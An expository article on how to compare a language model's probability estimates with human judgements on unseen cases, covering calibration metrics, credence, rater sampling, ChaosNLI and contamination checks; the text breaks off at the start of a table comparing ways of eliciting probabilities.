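# Comparing a language model's probability estimates with human judgements on unseen cases, and what agreement shows about the model's beliefs

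## Outcomes, human judgements, model outputs and internal beliefs

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each piece of text that could come next. Chat assistants run on such models, so anyone can ask one how likely it is that a product will sell or that a story is true. Psychologists have asked people such questions for decades, and researchers can give people and models the same new cases and compare their answers. The comparison is easy to misread because "the probability" can mean how often something happens, what people say about it, what the model outputs, or a belief the model might hold.

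An outcome frequency is how often events of a given kind happen, or how often answers of a given kind are correct, so it always depends on the kind chosen. Take the sentence "Someone is about to stay awake for 5 days." People have stayed awake for longer than that. Gillin's *How Long Can Humans Stay Awake?* reports that 17-year-old Randy Gardner stayed awake for 264 hours in 1965 for a science fair, and that several research subjects have lasted eight to ten days under careful monitoring. The longest time listed by Guinness World Records is 453 hours and 40 minutes, by Robert McDonald in 1986, according to Atwal's *What's the limit to how long a human can stay awake?* How often people stay awake for 5 days depends on which people and what period we count. The frequency will be tiny among all adults in a given year, and may be quite high among volunteers in a sleep laboratory.

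*Is This Just Fantasy?* (Lepori, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses data from an earlier psychology experiment in which adults sorted events into possible and impossible. All of them said it was possible to stay awake for 5 hours, 53% said so for 5 days, and 5% for 5 years. A human judgement distribution is the spread of answers that a group gives to one case. The 53% is a share of votes. Nobody had to estimate a probability, and a person who was sure that 5 days is possible counted as much as one who guessed. Staying awake for 5 days is possible, so nearly half of the adults were wrong.

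The same researchers give two figures based on Gemma-2-9B, a fairly small Google model. Both come from regressions fitted to the human votes, so neither is raw model output. The first, 0.63, uses the probability that the model assigns to the sentence, and the second, 0.67, uses the model's activations (the numbers inside the network while it processes the sentence). The first is close to the human 53% because that regression hardly responds to the length of time, giving 0.59 for 5 hours and 0.60 for 5 years. The regression on activations responds much more, giving 0.94 for hours, 0.67 for days and 0.25 for years. If the researchers had asked the model how likely the event was, they would have got a stated probability, which is a different quantity: a number or phrase that the model writes in reply.

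Human judgements also depend on the question asked. In *Shades of Zero*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) asked 149 people to sort event descriptions into categories and another 50 to rate how likely the events were on a slider scored from 0 to 100. Impossible events, such as baking a cake inside a freezer, had a mean rating of 5.0, and nonsensical ones, such as baking a cake inside a sigh, had a mean of 4.2. The two sets of ratings were statistically indistinguishable, but the people who sorted the descriptions labelled the nonsensical ones "nonsense" 83% of the time and the impossible ones 24% of the time. Language models also gave the two kinds of sentence clearly different probabilities. A researcher who compares a model with "human judgement" therefore needs to specify whether that means votes, categories or ratings.

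### Three claims about one number

Suppose a model gives an event a probability of 70%. One claim is that the model is calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the cases to which it gives 70% come true. Another is that it agrees with people in the sense of being calibrated to human judgements, meaning that its probabilities for each case match the distribution of human judgements. A bolder claim is that 70% is the model's credence, its own degree of belief.

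Calibration and agreement with people are easy to confuse because both compare the same model output with a percentage. Baan, Fernández and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities*, write them as separate conditions. For calibration, pool all the cases where the model gives its chosen answer a probability $q$, and check that it is right in a share $q$ of them:

$$\Pr(\text{chosen answer is correct} \mid \text{probability} = q) = q$$

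For agreement with people, take a single case $x$ and check that the model's probability $f(k;x)$ for each answer $k$ equals the share of people who would give that answer:

$$\Pr(\text{a person answers } k \mid \text{case } x) = f(k;x)$$

Common explanations of calibration blur the difference between the model's answer being correct and an annotator choosing that label. According to one that Baan and colleagues discuss, an event with a probability of 70% "should occur 70% of the time", but the "event" could be either of these.

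Human judgements can differ from outcomes. For example, 80% of people might believe each claim in a set of 100, even though only 20 of the claims are true.

| | Probability given to every claim | People who believe each claim | Claims that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 80% | 20% |
| Model B | 20% | 80% | 20% |

Model A agrees with people perfectly and is badly calibrated. Model B is perfectly calibrated and disagrees with people on every claim.

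The claim about credence needs separate evidence. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, cite a warning from earlier machine-learning work that a model could be calibrated merely by imitating a calibrated person. A model might likewise agree with human judgements by reproducing what people typically say about staying awake for five days, without having any internal state that counts as a belief.

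### Where the model's probabilities come from

A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. The network turns each token of the input into a list of numbers and passes these lists through many layers, each of which adjusts them in the light of the surrounding tokens. At the end it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Logits can be positive or negative and do not add up to anything in particular. A function called the softmax converts them into probabilities. If token $k$ has logit $x_k$, its probability is

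$$p_k = \frac{e^{x_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{x_j/T}}$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The exponential makes every value positive, and the division makes them add up to 1. $T$ is the temperature, a setting that the user can often choose.

Suppose only three tokens can follow a question, "Yes", "No" and "Maybe", with logits 2, 1 and 0. At temperature $T = 1$, the softmax gives them probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The probability of "Yes" rises to 0.87 at $T = 0.5$ and drops to 0.51 at $T = 2$. The logits are the same in each case, so a token probability means little without the temperature. To write a reply, a program samples one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The probability of a longer string is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it.

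A token probability is the probability of a piece of text, and text can be improbable for reasons unrelated to how likely the thing it describes is. Hu and colleagues point out that "an airfryer" may get a lower probability than "an oven" after "baking a cake using" simply because people write the word less often. This is less of a problem when the prompt asks a question and the answer is a single token, such as "True" or "False". Even then, the token probability can differ from the probability the model states. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, note that either can be well calibrated when the other is not, and they treat hedging and refusals to answer as a third signal of confidence.

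We would expect token probabilities to match frequencies because of pretraining, the first and longest stage of a model's development. The model predicts the next token across a vast body of text, and after each prediction an algorithm adjusts the network to reduce a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. If a certain context continues with "mat" 30% of the time, the average loss is lowest when the model gives "mat" a probability of 0.3.

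*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) extends this reasoning from tokens to whole answers. If a model puts 70% of its probability on one answer to each of a set of questions but is right on only 60% of them, shifting some probability away from those answers would lower its loss, and pretraining should find so simple an improvement. This argument holds only if the model can predict which answer it will reach before it begins to write. The researchers tested this by sampling 50 replies to each question, grouping them by meaning and treating the share of the largest group as the model's probability. Among models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, nearly all those that had only been pretrained were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. They were no longer well calibrated when they reasoned step by step on mathematics problems,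 as expected, since a model can seldom predict the result of a long calculation before doing it.

After pretraining, a language model only continues text. To make a chat assistant, developers train it further on example replies and then usually apply reinforcement learning. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes reinforcement learning as a process that rewards whole replies, changes token probabilities accordingly, and uses a constraint to keep the model close to the original. Rewarding good replies gives no particular reason to expect the model's probabilities to match frequencies.

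Tuning can make a model's calibration considerably worse. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested six open-weight models (models that anyone can download) on multiple-choice exam questions before and after tuning. The chat version of Llama 3.1 8B answered 69% of the questions correctly, up from 63% before tuning, but its expected calibration error (where 0 is perfect) rose from 0.07 to 0.17. The average rise across the six models was 0.158.

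It is less clear which stage of tuning does the harm. Nakkiran and colleagues compared versions of one Mistral model and found that calibration was still fairly good after training on example replies but poor after a later stage of training on preferences. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports a steadier decline on a different task, in which a model has to produce answers in prescribed proportions. For the OLMo-2 family, the distance from the target proportions (0 would be a perfect match) was 0.236 after pretraining, 0.321 after training on example replies, and 0.411 and 0.442 after the next two stages. The tasks differ enough that both findings could be true. It is hard to say how far either applies to the leading commercial models, because Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the public reports on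 nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

### Measuring calibration and discrimination

Most work on language models uses the definition of calibration in Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*: for every $p$ between 0 and 1, a share $p$ of the predictions made with probability $p$ should be correct. In a finite set of cases, few predictions have exactly the same probability, so an evaluator sorts them into bins, such as 0 to 10% and 10 to 20%. A reliability diagram plots the outcome frequency in each bin against the average predicted probability. If calibration is perfect, every point lies on the diagonal, and points below it mean that the probabilities were too high.

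The expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses the diagram into one number. If bin $m$ holds $n_m$ of the $N$ cases, with average probability $\bar p_m$ and outcome frequency $\bar y_m$, then

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\lvert \bar y_m - \bar p_m \rvert$$

The Brier score does without bins. It is the average squared distance between the probability $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

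$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower values are better for both. The Brier score also rewards honest estimates, because the expected penalty for stating $p$ when an event has true probability $q$ is $(p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$, which is smallest when $p = q$.

Suppose a model judges 20 events. It gives 90% to ten of them, of which eight happen, and 50% to the other ten, of which four happen. Both bins are off by 0.1, so the ECE is 0.10. The squared errors add up to 4.2, which makes the Brier score 0.21. A forecaster who knows only that 12 of the 20 events happen, and gives every event 60%, has an ECE of 0, even though those forecasts don't show which events were more likely.

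The forecaster lacks discrimination, the ability to rank cases that come true above cases that do not. A common measure is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen case that came true received a higher probability than a randomly chosen case that did not, with ties counting half. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

| Forecaster | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, saying 90% or 50% | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.71 |
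| Same model, corrected to 80% or 40% | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| Always 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |

Correcting the model's numbers removes the calibration error and leaves the ranking as it was. The forecaster who always says 60% ties with the corrected model on ECE and has the worst Brier score of all. A decomposition that Allan Murphy published in 1973, which *Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions* (2023) sets out for yes-or-no events, accounts for the difference. With $\bar y$ for the base rate, the overall share of events that happen,

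$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}(\bar p_m - \bar y_m)^2}_{\text{miscalibration}} - \underbrace{\sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}(\bar y_m - \bar y)^2}_{\text{discrimination}} + \underbrace{\bar y(1-\bar y)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

For the original model this gives 0.01 − 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.21. For the constant forecaster the first two terms are zero, so the total is 0.24.

A correction method can lower calibration error while making a classifier less accurate. *Calibration in Context* (Resin, 2026) re-examined a method that earlier researchers had praised for its low calibration error on image classifiers. On one standard set of images, the method cut average miscalibration to less than a tenth of its former level, but the share of images labelled correctly fell from 78% to 48%. ECE also changes with the number of bins, and a bin that mixes probabilities that are too high with others that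 are too low can show no error. An ECE reported without a Brier score or an AUROC is therefore weak evidence that a model's probabilities carry information.

### Credence

All of these measures compare numbers with outcomes. A credence, by contrast, is a degree of belief in a proposition, from 0 for certainty that it is false to 1 for certainty that it is true. A person can have a credence of 0.7 that it will rain without telling anyone.

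One tradition ties credence to betting. *Betting Interpretation and the Problem of Interference* (Rabinowicz and Eriksson, 2014) describes a bet on a proposition as having a price $C$ and paying a stake $S$ if the proposition is true. The bet is fair for an agent who is willing both to buy it and to sell it, and the agent's credence is then $C/S$. For example, someone who would buy or sell for £6 a ticket that pays £10 if a certain volunteer stays awake for five days has a credence of 0.6 that the volunteer will do so. Bruno de Finetti held that a degree of belief is nothing more than such a betting rate. Frank Ramsey, in 1926, used betting rates to measure belief, which he took to be whatever makes a person ready to act. Later work, especially Leonard Savage's, moved from bets to choices in general. If an agent's preferences are consistent enough, one can work out from them a single set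 of credences that the agent acts as if it had.

Keeling and Street call this approach behaviourist and contrast it with a mentalist one, which treats credences as real psychological states that, together with the agent's desires, cause its behaviour. On the mentalist view, consistent bets are evidence of a credence because the credence helps cause them. Keeling and Street think researchers who write about a model's "confidence" usually mean it in the mentalist sense, since these researchers present it as insight into how the model works and seldom look at the model's choices.

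## Choosing unseen cases and collecting human judgements

### Three kinds of human number

People's likelihood ratings, their votes and their confidence in their own answers can give three different numbers for the same case. Suppose we ask ten people whether a new café will still be open in a year. Six put the chance at 90% and would answer "yes", and four put it at 30% and would answer "no". Their average estimate is 66%, and 60% of them would answer "yes". Their average confidence in their own answer is 82%, because someone who gives the café a 30% chance is 70% sure of "no". A model that gives the café a 66% chance matches the average estimate but not the other two numbers.

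| Human number | Question for people | Model quantity to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimate | How likely is it, from 0 to 100? | Stated probability of the event, on the same scale |
| Share who choose a label | Will it happen, yes or no? | Token probabilities of the labels, or the share of each label over many sampled replies |
| Confidence in one's own answer | How sure are you that your answer is right? | The model's probability that its own answer is correct |

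The average estimate allows the most direct comparison, because people and the model can answer the same question. In *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026) collected ratings for 210 pairs of sentences, such as "A drought occurred in the region" followed by "The crops perished". Between 25 and 30 people rated how likely the second sentence was, given the first. Eight models each answered the same question 30 times per pair. The average of a model's 30 replies can fairly be compared with the human average. The spread of the replies is harder to interpret, because people have had different experiences, while replies from one model differ only through random sampling.

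Token probabilities for "yes" and "no" are a poor match for people's average estimate. They are closer in kind to the share of people who vote "yes", which can be very different. If everyone thinks the café has a 55% chance, everyone may vote "yes", so the share is 100% while the average estimate is 55%. Even when compared with vote shares, token probabilities are ambiguous. Baan and colleagues ask whether a model that spreads its probability evenly over the possible labels is indicating that people would choose each label equally often or that its own answer is unreliable. A researcher could avoid this ambiguity by asking the model what percentage of people would say "yes". A good match would then show that the model can predict people's opinions, but not that it shares them.

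Confidence in one's own answer makes sense only when the answer can be right or wrong. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025) compares the calibration and discrimination of this confidence in people and models. Researchers can collect people's confidence along with their votes. In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026), annotators mark each possible label for an image "yes", "no" or "unsure", and the proportion of "unsure" marks measures that person's uncertainty. With such data, a researcher can distinguish a 60/40 split among people who are certain from the same split among people who are guessing.

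### The case against the majority label

Many evaluations treat the majority vote on each case as the correct label and measure calibration against it. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) argue in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* that this is a mistake whenever people have real grounds to disagree.

Suppose people split 60/40 on every case, and a model reports 0.6 for the more popular label every time. The model has described human opinion perfectly. Its preferred label also matches the majority in every case, so its accuracy is 100%. Its average probability is 60%, and the expected calibration error is the gap between the two, 0.4. For any model that reports the human shares exactly,

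$$\text{ECE} = 1 - \text{average share of the most popular label}$$

To bring this error down to zero, the model would have to report 100% on cases where four people in ten disagree.

The effect is large on real data. Baan and colleagues calculated the error of an imaginary classifier that reports the exact human shares on a set of disputed sentence pairs. Its error was 0.25, compared with 0.14 for a real classifier that was not given the shares. Rescaling the real classifier's probabilities cut its error to 0.03, but reduced their average distance from the human shares only from 0.26 to 0.22, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1.

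The penalty also grows as more people vote on each case, so better human data make a model that matches the true split exactly look worse. If the true split is 60/40 and the model reports 0.6, a single randomly chosen person agrees with the model's preferred label 60% of the time, and the calibration error is 0. The majority of five people agrees with it 68% of the time, which gives an error of 0.08. The majority of 100 agrees about 97% of the time, which gives an error of 0.37.

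The argument does not apply to questions whose answers are independent of the votes. For example, if the question is whether anyone can stay awake for five days, the model should be scored against the truth, whatever the majority thinks. For questions about what people think, the target should be the share of people who chose each answer. The majority label is the right target only for predicting which side will win a vote. In that case, a probability close to 1 is correct for a 60/40 split among 100 people.

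### How many raters each case needs

A share estimated from a few people is imprecise. If a share $p$ of the population would choose a label and $n$ randomly chosen people vote, the standard error of the observed share is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

| Raters per case | Standard error of a 60% share |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 0.15 |
| 20 | 0.11 |
| 50 | 0.07 |
| 100 | 0.05 |

With five raters, the range within two standard errors of 60% covers most of the scale, so a model that reports 30% might be right. For average ratings, the standard error is the standard deviation of the ratings divided by $\sqrt{n}$. If ratings of one event have a standard deviation of 20 points, 25 raters give a standard error of 4 points.

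The number of raters worth paying for depends on what the researcher wants to measure. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, trained classifiers on label shares estimated from 3, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 raters per item. Ten raters were enough for 87 to 95% of the possible improvement in matching the human shares. The classifiers needed between 20 and 50 before their uncertainty tracked which items raters disagreed about, because that depends on labels that few raters choose. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026), which studies how polarised raters are, also found little gain beyond about 20 per item.

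These figures suit claims about a whole set of cases. In training, errors on individual items partly cancel out over thousands of items. They don't cancel out in a claim about a single case, and with 20 raters, the share who give a particular answer still has a standard error of 0.11.

A researcher who can collect 10,000 judgements could get 10 ratings for each of 1,000 cases or 100 ratings for each of 100 cases. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites work showing that the better choice depends on the aim, and that under some assumptions, labelling new items is better than adding labels to old ones when the budget is large enough. More cases help to estimate the average agreement over a type of event, while more ratings per case help to identify where the model and people disagree. More ratings per case also raise the noise ceiling, the highest agreement that any model could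 reach. A reasonable compromise is to collect 20 to 30 ratings for every case and 100 for a random subset.

### ChaosNLI and its disputed items

The best-known data of this kind come from natural language inference, a task in which people read two sentences and decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). In *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?*, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) built the ChaosNLI dataset by collecting 100 labels for each of 4,645 items. A third of the items come from a related task, in which people choose the better of two explanations for how a story gets from its beginning to its end.

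One item describes a woman sitting on a bench wearing headphones, and the second sentence says she is listening to music. Three of the five original annotators said the second sentence followed from the first, so that became the official answer. Of the 100 new annotators, 93 chose "neutral". On other items, no answer has a clear majority. Choi (2026), in *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?*, gives the example of "Tourist Information offices can be very helpful", followed by a claim that some are very unhelpful. Out of 100 people, 25 said the second sentence followed, 49 chose "neutral" and 26 saw a contradiction.

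ChaosNLI contains far more disagreement than ordinary text, because its 3,113 items from the two standard inference datasets, SNLI and MNLI, are all ones on which only three of the five original annotators had agreed. The new majority label differed from the old one in 25% of the selected SNLI items and 32% of the selected MNLI items, but these make up only about 4% and 5% of the full sets. Nie and colleagues also collected new labels for 100 SNLI items on which all five annotators had agreed. The entropy of the new labels, a measure of spread that is 0 when everyone agrees, averaged 0.31 for those items and 0.80 for the selected ones.

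Because of this selection, ChaosNLI is a demanding test of whether a model can match divided opinion but a poor measure of how well models match people in general. Choi therefore limits every claim to low-agreement items. A new study could draw cases at random and add a group of disputed ones, as long as it reports results for the two groups separately.

ChaosNLI's percentages are shares of votes, not estimates of likelihood. The instructions told people who felt uncertain to pick the best category anyway.

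### Scales, instructions and raters

People and models need the same scale, explained in the same words. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) defines 0 for the models it tests as an event that will definitely not happen, 50 as a coin flip, and 100 as an event that definitely will happen. It includes these definitions because some models in early trials read the scale backwards and gave higher numbers to less likely events.

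Kamath and colleagues gave people a slider from 0 to 100 with a guide to what each range meant, and gave the models the same guide. People worked through five practice examples with feedback. Practice makes ratings easier to compare, but it also pushes people towards the researchers' reading of the scale. The researchers kept the raw ratings rather than rescaling each person's to a common average and spread. They argue that somebody who never goes above 95 has chosen never to call an event certain. This seems right for a comparison with probabilities, since a rescaled rating is no longer a probability.

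Every individual rating is worth keeping along with the average, because an average of 50 could come from 30 people who all said 50, or from 15 who said 10 and 15 who said 90. Kamath and colleagues found no item for which people closely agreed on a middling likelihood, so an average near 50 usually comes from widely spread ratings.

Instructions can create or suppress disagreement among annotators. Baan and colleagues (2024) draw on a distinction between descriptive instructions, which invite annotators to give their own views, and prescriptive instructions, which ask everyone to apply the same rule. A researcher who wants to measure the distribution of human judgements needs descriptive instructions, because detailed rules would remove the differences under study.

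Careless raters are hard to identify because the usual sign, disagreement with other raters, is part of the data here. Nie and colleagues therefore began by finding items on which more than 95% of 50 people agreed. New raters had to label five of these correctly, and then reach 75% on another 10 to 12. After that, about one item in ten was a hidden check. For the SNLI and MNLI items, 40% of applicants failed the entry test and the later checks blocked another 14%. Because the check items are nearly unanimous, the procedure should catch inattention without excluding people who hold unusual views on disputed items.

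Such checks no longer keep out raters who use AI. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) describes building an automated survey respondent that passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of attention checks, including logic puzzles and questions designed to expose machines. People also paste in answers from chatbots. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran surveys with 250 people in the summer of 2025. They estimated that fewer than 10% of respondents on the recruitment platform Prolific used a language model, compared with more than 80% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. They could not be certain who had used one, and relied mainly on signs such as copying and pasting.

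Raters' use of chatbots matters more here than in most surveys, because if some of the "human" ratings come from a chatbot, the study partly compares one model with another, and agreement may rise for that reason alone. Xu and Malkin recommend recording keystrokes and asking raters directly whether they used AI. Trying to prevent AI use can also do harm, since disabling copy and paste lowered the quality of answers on Mechanical Turk. Slider ratings leave no text to inspect, so it helps to ask for a short written explanation on a few items.

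The choice of raters also determines whose judgements the model is matching. Kamath and colleagues recruited 328 native English speakers in the United Kingdom, the United States and Canada, so their averages describe that group. A 60/40 split across a whole sample might not describe anyone in it, since half the raters could vote 90/10 and the other half 30/70. Researchers can look for such groups if they store an anonymous identifier and basic background information with each rating. Many studies don't give readers enough information to check for them. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, used a language model to examine reports of 2,667 annotation tasks from 2018 to 2025 and found that they often left out annotators' training, language proficiency, pay and level of agreement, especially when the purpose was to evaluate a model.

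A small repeat of the survey shows how stable the average human ratings are. Kamath and colleagues had 30 new people rate 30 of their items, and the new averages had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the originals. With another 30 people and slightly different instructions, the correlation was 0.97.

### Telling mistakes from real disagreement

Some disagreement between raters comes from misreading a sentence or clicking the wrong button, and a model should not have to reproduce those errors. Adding more raters does not solve the problem, because it gives a more precise estimate of a vote share that still includes the errors.

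In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) built a dataset, VariErr, from 500 ChaosNLI items and identified labelling errors by asking annotators to review their own reasons. Four annotators labelled every item and wrote a sentence explaining each label. They could give several labels or say "I don't know". At least a month later, the same four saw all 1,933 explanations without names and judged whether each one made sense for its label. A label counted as an error if nobody who had given it still accepted their own explanation.

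In one item, the first sentence says that newspaper inserts might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each, and the second says that they can cost as much as \$5. One of the four annotators first thought that the second sentence followed from the first, but all four later rejected that explanation. Two annotators chose "neutral" because the text gives no maximum price, and everyone accepted their reasons. The fourth chose "contradiction" and later rejected that label, but two of the others found the explanation sensible, so whether the label counts as valid depends on whose judgement is used.

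Over the whole dataset, the annotators withdrew about 15% of the distinct labels in this way. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.35 to 0.50. It rose to 0.69 when the researchers kept only explanations that at least two of the other three annotators accepted. Some rise is expected because deleting rejected labels leaves less to disagree about. The number of labels that remained is more informative. An average of 1.5 per item survived the annotators' review of their own labels, which suggests that much of the disagreement was real. Filtering by peer review is riskier because it can delete a sincere minority view.

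The method took each annotator about 41 hours for 500 items. The four annotators were master's students in computational linguistics and one of the researchers, so they don't represent the general public. For likelihood ratings, a less time-consuming version would have a subset of people rate some of the same cases twice, a month apart, and give a reason each time. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) uses VariErr's two rounds to separate people's inconsistency with themselves from stable differences between people. For example, someone who rates an event at 80 in March and 30 in April is probably unsure or careless, while two people who give 80 and 30 both times really disagree.

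### Three grades of novelty

The researcher next decides how new the cases should be. The weakest kind of unseen case is a new item from a familiar source. Kohli, for example, trained a classifier on 2,179 ChaosNLI items and tested it on 467 others. Success on such a test shows that what the classifier learned extends beyond its training items. It may not extend much further, because items from one source tend to share topics, phrasing and their writers' habits. A large language model's pretraining data may also have included the whole collection, even the items the researcher set aside.

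To make the test harder, a researcher might rephrase every question, or calibrate the model on household events and test it on business ones. If the agreement remains, it did not depend on familiar sentences or on the quirks of one dataset. People should judge the reworded questions too. If rewording moves the human average by 2 points and the model's answer by 20, the model is reacting to something in the phrasing that people ignore. Lower agreement on a new subject is harder to interpret, because the model may simply know less about it.

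Events after the model's training cut-off, the date at which its training data end, give the best protection against copying, because the model cannot have read how they turned out. If its probabilities still match people's estimates, it must have drawn on general knowledge, such as how often cafés close. If they also match the outcomes, the model can forecast. However, success does not show much original thought, because a question about a future event can closely resemble thousands of old ones, and both people and models can answer it from how often such events happen.

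A model's training data can also contain opinions about an event that had not yet happened. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, give the example of whether an AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. People had been betting on this and explaining their reasoning on the prediction site Manifold since May 2023. A model trained on those pages could match the crowd's estimates by repeating them. The human judgements, like the event, therefore need to come after the training data.

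People and models should also have the same information. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares models' research ideas with papers published in 2026. The models could look up only work from 2025 or earlier, but the human researchers may have read work from 2026, so the study treats the human result as a reference line rather than as part of a fair comparison. In a survey about future events, researchers can easily collect both sets of answers in the same week and give people and models the same short background text.

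### Contamination and how to check for it

Contamination occurs when test material was also in the model's training data. The training data might include the text of a case, its correct answer or outcome, or the human ratings, and each of these spoils a comparison in a different way.

Kamath and colleagues took their sentence pairs from a set of commonsense questions published in 2011, which asked readers to choose the more likely of two results. A model could well have seen those questions and learned that "The crops perished" is the better answer. It could not have learned from them that people rate this answer at, say, 85 out of 100, because nobody had yet collected those ratings. Comparing the model with the new ratings is therefore a fair test of its numerical estimates, but a weaker test of how well it ranks the two results. The ratings are now public, so later models may have seen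 them.

Published human ratings are the most serious source of contamination for this kind of study, because a model could give human-like ratings by recalling them. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (Conde, Grandury and colleagues, 2025) discusses this problem for ratings of words, such as how concrete "table" or "freedom" is. A model might do well on words in a published list and badly on new ones. Models do seem to absorb such material. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) tested 21 models on four common psychological questionnaires and found that the models could recall the questions, apply the scoring rules, and adjust their answers to reach a target score.

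The surest way to check that a case is unseen is to search the training data. Most developers do not release theirs, so this works only for fully open models. Researchers can instead train their own model, or study only settings that they can verify came after the training cut-off (*This human study did not involve human subjects*, 2026). Human data collected before the cut-off but released after it can serve the same purpose. *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (2026) tested a model with a cut-off of April 2023 on the 2021 round of a long-running American household survey, which was released in October 2024.

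One way to test whether a closed model has memorised an item is to show it half of the item and see whether it can finish it. *DeepResearch Arena* (2025) cuts each item at the punctuation mark nearest its middle and measures how closely the model's continuation matches the real second half. A near-exact match suggests memorisation, but a poor match is only weak evidence against it, since a model can remember an answer without being able to recite the question. Researchers can test for memorised ratings in a similar way, by showing the model ten items from a published table with their averages and asking for the averages of the next ten. Answers accurate to the decimal place would suggest that the model had memorised the table.

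Rewording questions is another way to check whether a model has seen them before. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reworded questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for models. Average accuracy across six models fell by 7 percentage points, and by almost 20 points in law and ethics. The study presents this as evidence that the models had partly learned the questions' wording. Some of the fall could also come from sensitivity to phrasing, so the test is stronger when newly written questions are reworded too, for comparison.

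The most direct way to check for leaked ratings is to write new cases that resemble the published ones, have people rate both sets, and see whether the model agrees with people less on the new set. If people's ratings are equally repeatable on both sets, a large drop in agreement suggests that the published ratings were in the model's training data.

Telling a model to ignore an outcome it knows does not make the case unseen. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) examines forecasts of past events by models given this instruction. A model could follow the instruction in its written reasoning and still get better Brier scores because it knew the outcome.

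### Writing, dating and splitting the cases

Newly written cases, rated by newly recruited people and kept offline until the models have answered, avoid most of these problems. They work best in sets where only one detail varies. Hu and colleagues wrote 70 openings, such as "chilling a drink using", and gave each several endings, among them "ice", "snow", "fire" and "yesterday". Because the opening stays the same within a set, a difference in ratings must come from the ending. Each person saw only one ending per opening, in random order, so that nobody could rate an item by comparing it with the other endings. A model should likewise get each case in a fresh conversation.

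Each question about the future needs a record of when it opened, when people and the model answered it, and when the outcome became known. *WorldReasoner* (2026) drops a question for any model whose training cut-off came after the question opened, because the training data might contain relevant information. The same question can therefore be valid for one model but not for another.

Published cut-off dates are approximate. *OracleProto* (2026) cites evidence that a model's effective cut-off varies with the source and the topic. Paleka and colleagues found that one version of GPT-4o, with an official cut-off of October 2023, responded that it had no information about a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in November 2023. When told that its cut-off was November, it gave the correct date. The answer might have been a guess, because newspapers had discussed the visit in October. Paleka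 and colleagues suggest leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cut-off, or using the model's release date, which is a firm limit as long as nobody adds newer facts to its standing instructions. Web search should be off, or equally available to every model and person.

A model can infer the answers to some questions about past events without any information about the events themselves. Suppose a researcher in 2025 tests a model on a question from 2021, whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a model that has the date of the test can infer that the answer is "no", because a "yes" could not yet have been confirmed. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one well-known forecasting dataset had resolved early in this way. Researchers can avoid this problem by including only questions for which every possible answer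 could have been confirmed by the time of the test.

The last step is to divide the cases into a calibration set, for choosing the prompt and adjusting the model's estimates, and a test set that isn't used until the end. All the cases in a family should go in the same set. If "chilling a drink using ice" is in the calibration set, "chilling a drink using snow" is too similar to count as an unseen test case. For dated questions, the calibration set should come from an earlier period than the test set. Several periods are better than one, because a single event, such as a presidential election, can decide dozens of questions at once, and a model that guessed that event correctly by luck would seem skilled.

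Raters can also be split into training and test groups. In one check, Kohli trained classifiers on the labels of 80 of the 100 ChaosNLI annotators and tested them against the labels of the other 20, so that the quirks of particular people could not carry over from training to test. This makes the target noisier, since a 60% share estimated from 20 people has a standard error of 0.11.

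## Getting a probability from the model and calibrating it

The five common ways of getting a probability from a language model can produce very different numbers for the same case. Correcting the numbers using the calibration set removes some of these differences, but others remain because the methods measure different things.

| Method | Procedure | Cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
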